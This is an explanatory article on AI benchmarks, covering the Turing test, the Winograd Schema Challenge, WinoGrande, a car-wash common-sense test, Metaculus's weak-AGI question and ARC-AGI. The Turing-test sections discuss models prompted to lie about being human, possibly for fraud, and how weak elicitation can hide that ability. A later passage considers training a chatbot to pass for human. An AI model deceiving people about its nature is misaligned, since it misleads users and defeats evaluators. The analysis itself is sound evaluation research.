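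Rapaport thinks what intelligence really is matters less than whether people consider a machine intelligent, and people already accept what language models tell them without any formal test. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) instead called for a new benchmark, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026).

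### Hidden knowledge and honest failures

Turing's machine had to get its sums wrong to pass, and the same problem now applies to almost all of a modern model's knowledge. The model has to predict what an ordinary student would not know and leave it out of its answers. Interrogators tended to judge more accurately when they based their verdicts on what a witness didn't know. One participant decided that a witness was human because it had made an error, and another because it didn't know something that any AI should know.

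Doing this well takes some skill, since the model needs a fairly accurate picture of what ordinary people know. But having to do it makes the test a bad measure of general ability. In the standard measurement model, λ is how strongly the score responds to the construct, and a good test needs λ to be positive at every level of ability. In the Turing test, λ is probably positive for weak systems, because a chatbot that loses track of a conversation would score higher if it could follow it. For a system that knows far more than any person, each further display of knowledge lowers the score. The test therefore can't show how far a model has gone beyond the human level or reliably rank two models that are both beyond it.

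A capable model may also fail because it doesn't pose as a person. In 19 percent of games, interrogators asked the witness directly whether it was human. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. Before their experiment, Temtsin and colleagues asked each candidate chatbot whether it was a bot and rejected any that said yes. Most users would want a chatbot to answer that question honestly, and its answer reveals nothing about its intelligence.

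This matters to anyone using the test to rule out a danger. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could impersonate people in a fraud, and tries only the basic prompt. Among undergraduates, GPT-4.5 would have won 28 percent of its games, not significantly more than ELIZA, and the developer might have decided there was little to worry about. Adding one paragraph about an introverted young person raised the figure to 69 percent. The difference came from elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". A low score may mean that a model lies badly or that the prompt didn't get it to lie, and a fraudster may be able to write a prompt that does.

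## The Winograd Schema Challenge and common-sense reasoning

A chatbot in a Turing test can answer a hard question with a joke or change the subject. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that prevents this. The test-taker reads a short text with an ambiguous pronoun and picks which of two things the pronoun refers to. Levesque called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

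Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the Turing test rewards deception and evasion, and that two judges who read the same transcript may disagree. They wanted a broad test that native English speakers would find easy and anyone could mark. Captchas, the distorted digits that websites used to screen out bots, are easy for people and easy to mark, but they are too narrow, because a program could learn to read digits without being able to do anything else.

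### A sentence and its twin

The standard example of a Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. To get both right, a reader seems to need the rule that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Neither sentence states that rule.

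The twin sentence guards against shortcuts, such as always picking the subject of the sentence or the noun nearest the pronoun. Because the twins have the same grammar, a rule like this gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. The designers planned to show a program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so the rule would score about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

The wording of a question can also give the answer away. Levesque and his co-authors ruled out a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast. A bus can go fast too, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted every schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that simply counting which words occur together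 in a large body of text would not reveal the answer. A program would then need background knowledge to do better than guessing.

Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that it would be doing something we would call thinking in a person. Both claims assume that resolving ambiguous sentences depends on common sense. This belief is much older than the test, and *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Browning and LeCun, 2023) traces it to the 1950s.

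### From guessing to 90 percent

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the set most researchers used has only 273 sentences. The organisers of a 2016 competition therefore saved the true schemas for a second round. The first round had 60 ambiguous pronouns without twins, most of them from published books and articles. Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to a system that scored at least 90 percent in both rounds and came within 5 percent of human performance. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that the organisers had tried a larger pool of questions on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time. The organisers then kept the questions on which people agreed most reliably.

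Four teams entered six systems. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports a best score of 58 percent (35 of 60), achieved after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input. No team reached the second round, and the organisers never held the competition again. Soon after the contest, Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* described the required mix of language and knowledge as "far out of reach for machines".

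The Winograd Schema Challenge was out of reach for about three years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the chronology. In 2018 a rule-based program that searched the web became the first to beat chance on the full set of 273 sentences, with 57 percent. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-authors reached 72.5 percent with BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text. By November another team had reached 90.1 percent with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

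Whether RoBERTa's 90.1 percent matches human accuracy depends on which human baseline is used. One study had put human accuracy at 92.1 percent and another at 96.5. Under the competition's rule, RoBERTa's score would be close enough to the first figure but not the second.

### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), the team behind the 90.1 percent score, did not trust it. In *WinoGrande*, they suspected that people who write test questions unknowingly leave patterns in them, and that models learn these patterns. They built a much larger test and tried to remove the patterns automatically.

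The researchers began by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write pairs of nearly identical sentences. Each worker had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the topics varied. The workers wrote 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and 53,000 passed.

To prepare the questions for the filter, called AFLITE, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. In each round of filtering, they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and had them predict the answers to the rest from the numbers alone. If at least 75 percent of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained a giveaway. They deleted up to 500 of the most predictable of these questions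 each round, and stopped when fewer than 500 met the 75 percent threshold. The filtered test has 12,282 questions. They also released 31,000 of the rejected questions as training material.

In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to without knowing anything about monkeys, by matching the positive word to the toy the monkey loves and the negative word to the toy it ignores. No single word association reveals the answer, so a person checking for such associations could easily miss the problem.

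People scored 94.0 percent on WinoGrande and RoBERTa scored 79.1. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the blank that replaces the pronoun in this test, its score fell to 50 percent, which suggests that the filter had removed most of the simple giveaways. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* presented the new test as evidence that machines don't really understand what they read or write.

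Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. But by 2021 a larger model had reached about 91 percent after training only on existing questions, from WinoGrande and other common-sense datasets.

That left a gap of three points, too small to measure much progress, especially as *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) later found faults in 82 of the 1,267 questions that researchers usually report on. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used WinoGrande in the first version of its public leaderboard and has since archived that version. A Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" still includes a Winograd condition, and *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025) still uses WinoGrande to compare models' common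 sense.

### Giveaways and paired scoring

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for remaining giveaways by deleting the information a reader needs to answer. One version removed both nouns, so the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". A person could only guess at the answer, so a model that beats chance on a large set of such fragments is probably using a giveaway.

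They also changed the scoring. Under the old rule a system earned a point for each correct sentence. Under theirs it earns a point only if it gets both twins right. For a system that guesses, this halves the expected score:

P(one sentence right) = 1/2 = 50%

P(both twins right) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%

A program that always picks the first noun does even worse, falling from 50 percent to zero when a pair counts only if both sentences are right. A system that can solve 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40 would get 120 sentences right by solving them and about 40 by luck, for 160 of 200, or 80 percent. Scored by pairs, it would get 60 right plus about 10 by luck, or 70 percent, which is closer to the 60 percent it can solve.

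The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande.

| Test | What the model saw | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | Whole sentence | 90% | 79% |
| Original schemas | Nouns removed | 61% | 40% |
| Original schemas | Pronoun part only | 65% | 34% |
| WinoGrande | Whole sentence | 71% | 58% |
| WinoGrande | Nouns removed | 53% | 31% |
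| WinoGrande | Pronoun part only | 53% | 22% |
| Either | Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The experts' schemas contained more giveaways than the filtered questions. In one schema, Sam has broken his ankles and is walking with crutches, and in a month "they" should be unnecessary. The word "unnecessary" gives away the answer, because people use it to describe crutches much more often than ankles. An earlier study counted 37 such sentences among the 273, and *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) notes that models often do much better on these than on the rest.

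The percentages for the original schemas work out to 28 failed pairs out of 136, with exactly one sentence answered wrongly in each. The model therefore chose the same noun for both sentences in all 28 pairs, even though the changed word is meant to reverse the correct answer.

Paired scoring works only on questions that have a twin, and it can't catch a giveaway that works for both. WinoGrande's filter removed some giveaways, but it often deleted one half of a pair, which took away part of the protection against other giveaways. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the remaining questions had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56 percent. The same RoBERTa model scored 78 percent on the full set of development questions but only 71 percent on those that still had a twin.

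Elazar and colleagues' most serious objection was that models' apparent common sense came mostly from training on practice questions. They tested six models that had learned from ordinary text but had not trained on Winograd questions. The best got both twins right in 21 percent of WinoGrande pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A model trained on a sentence about steel being harder than wood may be able to answer a test question about a steel ball, but it will have learned nothing about styrofoam.

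Their evidence is more mixed on the original schemas, where the best unpractised model got 58 percent of pairs right. They discounted this result because of the giveaways, but even a practised model got only 40 percent when it was given fragments without the nouns. Contamination could also explain the score. Gevers and colleagues cite counts that found about 30 percent of the original schemas in one large collection of training text and about 58 percent in another.

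### Was the test defeated or passed?

Davis and Morgenstern helped design the challenge and later helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accept that machines had largely overcome it, but deny that this meant machines had common sense. In their view, the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning.

They write that their main mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve pronouns because people do. The test was also narrow. Only one schema dealt with what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any drew on crafts or farming. Test-takers did not have to give reasons for their answers, because nobody knew how to grade them. When other researchers later asked models to pick the correct explanation for an answer, models that had chosen the right noun often failed.

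Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources, as Kocijan later did.

Those who think the test was simply passed can cite its original rules. Levesque and his co-authors expected hand-built stores of knowledge to win, but they wrote that if statistics over large bodies of text worked better, "so be it". Rejecting a pass because the winner learned from text therefore looks like changing the rules afterwards. They also wrote that a system with statistics and no world knowledge would break the spirit of the test, but this counts against language models only if they have no world knowledge,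 which is disputed.

The objection about practice also applies to fewer models than it used to. GPT-3 scored 88 percent on the original schemas without being trained specifically for the task, though its training text contained some of the questions. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI found contamination in about 0.9 percent of the questions it sampled. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis does not cover models of this kind, and they think such models would probably solve new schemas on subjects the collection leaves out.

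Some evidence suggests that training on WinoGrande also helps with other tests. After this training, RoBERTa correctly answered 84 percent of the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects, without any training on COPA. The previous best was 76 percent. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that part of the gain might come from unintended clues to the answers that both datasets share.

*WinoWhat* supports each side on a different point. Gevers and colleagues reworded the WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end, and all ten models they tested lost between 6 and 12 percentage points, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78 to 70 percent. A person who understood the first version should understand the second. But memorisation had very little effect on the scores, so the models were not just reciting answers. The rewording also changed the scoring, which had been based on the probability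 the model gave to the words after the blank and was now based on the probability it gave to the words in the blank. Such probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that they don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. The ten models in *WinoWhat* all date from before 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

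The case that the 2019 models genuinely passed is therefore weak, because they needed thousands of practice questions and still failed a fifth of the pairs. The case is much stronger for GPT-4, which had little practice and little chance to memorise the answers.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if a car wash is 50 metres away and you want to wash your car, should you walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

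Li and colleagues saw that a right answer could also mislead. A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safe choice. If the trip is to buy a gift card instead, only the first kind of model will switch to walking. This pair of questions works like Levesque's twin sentences, but it tests a decision instead of the meaning of a pronoun.

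They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people rated each version, and only pairs with clear agreement went into the test. Ten models then answered each question seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding action, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it wasn't. The last column is the difference, which would be 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always chooses the more demanding action.

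| Test-taker | Necessary | Unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models in the first column but fourth on the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, which is good evidence for the view that language models have acquired common sense. The other nine did worse, though the comparison slightly favors the raters because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters had agreed. Newer models may well do better.

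Scoring questions individually can also make a remedy look better than it is. One change to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of questions where a hidden requirement applied, but it did not improve the model's score on the paired test. The change had therefore probably made the model more cautious in general.

Another experiment varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with public weights. A model that applied the rule about the car would prefer driving at every distance. Six preferred walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, and their preference changed with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving throughout, but its preference for walking to the coffee shop was weak even at 10 metres. Li and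 colleagues measured the models' immediate answers, so the result may not hold for models that reason first.

These models would probably answer correctly if asked whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. They have trouble applying that fact when the question doesn't mention it. A Winograd schema never tests this, because both candidate answers are in the text and the reader has only to choose between them.

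## The forecasting question that defines "weakly general AI"

A score of 90 percent on a Winograd test is one of four conditions in a forecast that people often quote as a date for human-level AI. Anthony (2020) posted the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, and asked when somebody would announce a single AI system that meets all four. About 1,800 people have answered. Metaculus combines their answers into a median, the date by which the forecasters as a group think there is a 50 percent chance that the announcement will have been made.

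Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording as it stood in March 2023. To count, a system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust Winograd test, such as WinoGrande;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
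- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

According to the question, all of this is easy for a typical college-educated person. That is generous, since three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile.

### Why four tests, and why one system

In the introduction, Anthony contrasts general AI with "narrow" systems, which could already recognise images or translate but could do little else. Anthony also complains that the dates in expert surveys varied widely. In one survey, half of the AI researchers thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought it wouldn't reach even odds until 2100 or later. Anthony wanted a tighter estimate, which required an event that people could recognise when it happened.

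A single test would not have been enough to show that a system is general. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that RoBERTa had already reached 90 percent on the original Winograd schemas, and nobody would have called it general. Because a system must pass all four tests, it can't make up for a missing ability with a very high score elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose a general system has a 90 percent chance of passing each test and a narrow one has a 30 percent chance. One pass is then three times as likely from the general system. If the results of the four tests are independent,

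P(general system passes all four) = 0.9⁴ = 66%

P(narrow system passes all four) = 0.3⁴ = 0.8%

and a full pass is 81 times as likely from the general system. The price is that a general system now fails about a third of the time. Failing one test was seven times as likely from the narrow system, but failing to pass all four is only about three times as likely, so a joint test is better for confirming an ability than for ruling it out.

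The real gain is smaller than 81 because the tests are not independent. Training on more text tends to improve conversation, Winograd scores and school mathematics together. The video game has the least in common with the rest, so it probably adds the most evidence.

Joining tests also affects what a forecast measures. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a system first meets each condition, and it keeps each ability once it has it, the date for all four is

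T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The slowest condition therefore sets the date, even if it is slow only because nobody has bothered to try it.

The requirement that the system be "unified" rules out four narrow programs placed behind one menu. One system has to do all the work and be able to discuss it, for instance by saying how it solved an SAT problem or how far it has got in the game. Anthony adds that this is not meant as a further test of introspection.

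Chatbots routinely explain their answers, so this part has become easy. The wording doesn't settle whether an AI agent may tackle *Montezuma's Revenge* by writing, training and running a small game-playing program. Some forecasters would call that program a specialised part added to pass one test, and others would call building it a good demonstration of general ability.

### What changed in the wording

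Early quotations of the question use its conditions to define "an artificial general intelligence". The March 2023 copy uses the same conditions to define an "AI system", under a title that refers to weakly general AI. Metaculus left the older title, which refers to the "first artificial general intelligence system", in one of the question's web addresses. It probably changed the title to distinguish the question from a stricter one that it also runs. The tests stayed equally hard, but a system that passed them would now be called only weakly general.

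It is less clear whether the SAT limit still applies. The cap of ten exams appears in early quotations and in the March 2023 copy, but some versions from 2026 leave it out, including a widely shared summary by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Summaries drop details, so this omission is poor evidence that Metaculus amended the rule.

Whether the limit applies matters because it is the question's only protection against contamination. If it does apply, few outsiders could check that a model meets it, since developers seldom publish their training data. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, one trader suspected that every current language model had seen SAT mathematics questions, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator chose to rely on expert consensus instead of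 the strict criteria. The Metaculus question never set a similar limit on Winograd sentences or on written guides to the Atari game.

### Three models for three conditions

On 14 February 2026, Mollick argued that the Atari game was the only test left to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT.

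Mollick's list contains three systems, each of which passes a different test, but the question requires a single system to pass every test.

This objection is correct but minor, because newer models can usually do what older ones could. For example, GPT-5 also passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, and it is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4 at school mathematics. A single model from 2026 could probably replace all three on Mollick's list.

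The individual passes are a bigger problem. GPT-3's 88 percent was below the required 90, and it came from the original Winograd schemas, which hardly count as a robust version. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only in conversations of at most five minutes. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) also misstates the SAT condition as about 75 percent accuracy, when the question asks for a score at the 75th percentile of students, which was 600 points in 2016. Read strictly, Mollick's evidence does not establish any of the three passes, though it makes a good case that a current model could achieve them if tested properly.

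Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, had similarly thought that a single model, a fine-tuned GPT-4, could meet the first three conditions and that *Montezuma's Revenge* was the obstacle.

Later models have come closer on games. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, half the time Anthony's question allows for the Atari game. But a Pokémon game waits for the player to choose a move, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps past moving enemies. A model that takes several seconds over each decision might need the game paused between frames. The phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours seems to allow this, though not explicitly.

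### A prize that no longer exists

The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019, a few months before the question opened. No jury can now award the silver medal, so anyone trying to meet the first condition has to reconstruct the contest. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) also depended on the prize. It opened two years after the last contest, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

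*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay from May 2023, describes the format of the finals up to 2018. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by bad luck.

The size of that effect is easy to work out. Suppose each judge gives one verdict, independently of the others, and a perfect imitator fools each with probability 1/2. It needs to fool at least two of the four:

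P(pass) = 1 − P(fools none) − P(fools one) = 1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 69%

A perfect imitator would miss the medal almost a third of the time. ELIZA, which won 23 percent of its games against Jones and Bergen's interrogators, would also have about a 23 percent chance of passing if the four judges were no better than those interrogators. Four verdicts are too few to distinguish a perfect imitator from a poor one with any confidence. Anthony requires the system to pass "reliably", which presumably means in more than one contest, but doesn't specify how many.

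*On the Loebner Silver Prize* nevertheless considers this the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. An SAT paper is the same for everyone who takes it, but a judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it. One participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible*, an online debate from the time of GPT-4, expected that model to fail because it played most board games badly and a judge could start a game over text.

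Judges can identify a commercial chatbot more easily by asking for something that its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Most people would not supply the instructions either, but they would probably say that they had no idea or ask why the judge wanted to know. A chatbot that replies with a paragraph about its guidelines reveals that it is a chatbot, however intelligent it is. A developer could train a version to deflect the question as a person would, but only if the developer wanted a model that was good at passing for human.

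Few developers have much reason to build a qualifying system, since it would give them a talking point but no prize money. In the same debate, another participant suggested that if OpenAI could already build one, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile. The work would include hiring judges, checking the training data for SAT papers and connecting the model to a game from the 1980s.

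Under the resolution rules, Metaculus can accept either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by developers that an existing system could meet the conditions. If forecasters dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The official date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be long before the ruling. This makes the question easier to settle but less objective, since the answer could depend on a company's word and the opinions of three people.

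Two narrower Metaculus questions had also closed by December 2024 but were still unresolved. Forecasters were at 60 percent on *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and 70 percent on *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* when the questions closed.

### How the date moved

Between 2020 and 2023, the community's median forecast date moved earlier by more than two decades. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early figures, and copies of the question's page give the later ones.

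| When | Median date | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | under 3 years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| Late July 2026 | September 2027 | 13 months |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast moved 18 months later, although models improved a great deal in that time. In March 2026, Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert and said that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. He must have meant the forecasts from autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release that November, because the median from earlier that year was in the 2040s.

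A median can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think the announcement has the same chance p of coming in any given month. The median wait m then satisfies

(1 − p)ᵐ = 1/2

and a wait of 24 months corresponds to a p of about 3 percent. After a month with no announcement, p is the same and so is the wait, which means that the median date has moved one month later. Over 18 such months it moves 18 months, which is how far it actually moved.

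It is unclear why p did not rise as the models improved. If forecasters had thought the models' ability was the main obstacle, stronger models should have shortened the expected wait. Perhaps they had realized that the remaining obstacles were the missing contest and the lack of anyone to run the tests. Some may have read the conditions more carefully. The group of forecasters also changed, as a few hundred new people joined.

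In the latest figures, from late July 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. Forecasters put a one-in-four chance on an announcement before 23 September 2026 and the same chance on one after 1 November 2029. The median had moved almost ten months earlier since June, when it was 23 June 2028.

It is hard to tell what caused the jump. Fable's success at Pokémon in June was relevant to the Atari condition. But in July AI also proved a series of mathematical theorems, which are not relevant to any of the four conditions. If the theorems moved the median, some forecasters were answering a broader question about AI progress than the one they were asked.

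### A date for what?

Readers often treat the median as a forecast of AGI in general. The Decoder presented it in 2023 as a date for "human-like AI". *Timelines to AGI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants to pause AI development, lists it alongside estimates by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (2023) wondered whether the forecasts might be the "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that it was time to act. But Leong noted that the forecasts concern when such systems become publicly known, which may be later than when they first exist.

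A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most office jobs. Each test is short, apart from the game, and none requires the system to manage a project for weeks or notice that its instructions were wrong, which is construct underrepresentation on a large scale. The conditions can also be too strict. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it handled most short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four scholars at its San Diego campus who concluded that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, AGI arrived before any system had met Metaculus' definition of weak AGI.

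The stricter Metaculus question comes closer to what most people mean by general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria, which also require a single unified system. The Turing test lasts two hours, the participants can exchange images and audio, and the judges are told to ask demanding questions. The system also needs expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car. These need only be things that "at least some humans" can do, whereas the weaker question refers to a typical college-educated person.

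The median for this question was February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 in late July. Robotics probably accounts for part of the gap between this forecast and the one for weakly general AI. A system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail the stricter test, though it would transform the economy. On the other hand, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might pass. That market stood at 76 percent in April 2026, but it had too few traders for the figure to mean much.

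A forecasting question can also define AGI more loosely. *Forecasting AGI* compares the stricter question with a Manifold market about AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It finds the Manifold version more subjective but closer to a real definition of AGI. That subjectivity makes it harder to decide whether the event has happened.

Lee's Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) makes this case against the annual *State of AI Report*. The report's 2026 edition ends a list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, so Lee asks how anyone will grade it a year later. The report grades its other predictions with some care. It counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and it judges a prediction with several parts on all of them, not just the easiest.

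Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, more than twenty years after the Metaculus date for weakly general AI. The two groups have different members, but much of the gap surely comes from their definitions. Readers can see that only because both groups wrote their definitions down.

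The best argument for Anthony's question is similarly that its conditions have stayed largely the same since 2020, so the forecast's move from 2050 to 2027 reflects a real change in what forecasters expect. If the question had asked about an undefined "AGI", they might only have changed their minds about what the word means. A fixed question can therefore be worth keeping even when it poorly matches the concept it is meant to capture, as long as people quote it as a forecast of when its own conditions will be met.

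It also needs somebody to run the test. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about a single score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles whose organisers test models and publish the results. The question opened in July 2024 and resolved on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's result. Its four forecasters had given a median of July 2026. Another Metaculus question about an AI system scoring 85 percent on ARC was still open in October 2025, with a median of April 2026, so the two questions evidently had different rules about which results count.

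## ARC-AGI and its three versions

The ARC puzzles in those two Metaculus questions come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet started in 2019, when he was a software engineer at Google. Unlike Turing and Levesque, Chollet began with a definition of intelligence and built a test to fit it. He and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and AI systems have reached high scores on all three.

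### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program may beat every living person and still be unable to learn draughts. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula credits a system that masters a task with

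D / (P + E)

and averages this over many tasks. D is how far the task goes beyond what the system's training covered, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed. If two people reach the same standard at a new card game, and neither knew a similar one, the one who needed 10 practice hands is more intelligent on this definition than the one who needed 10,000.

Nobody can easily measure how much a language model knew beforehand, so Chollet designed puzzles meant to keep P and E small for everyone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run the tests, explains the reasoning in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report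 on the third version. The rules use only ideas people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and it gives too few examples for methods that learn from thousands.

A made-up puzzle shows what this demands. In the first example, a green square outline sits in the middle of a black grid, and the cells inside it turn yellow in the answer. The rule might be to colour the middle of the grid. The second example rules that out, because the outline is in a corner and its inside still turns yellow. In the third, a lopsided but closed green loop fills with yellow, while a green square with one side missing stays black inside. The shape must therefore be closed, but it doesn't have to be square. The test grid has five green shapes, one of which has a gap a single cell wide. The test-taker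 must fill only the other four and get every cell right. A young child knows what "inside" means, so the difficulty lies in finding the rule.

For years, language models did poorly on the puzzles, while programs with no general ability did better. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

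### o3's score and its price

ARC Prize sorts its puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to a company's servers to test that company's models, so some might leak. ARC Prize uses the fully private set for contests, in which entries run offline.

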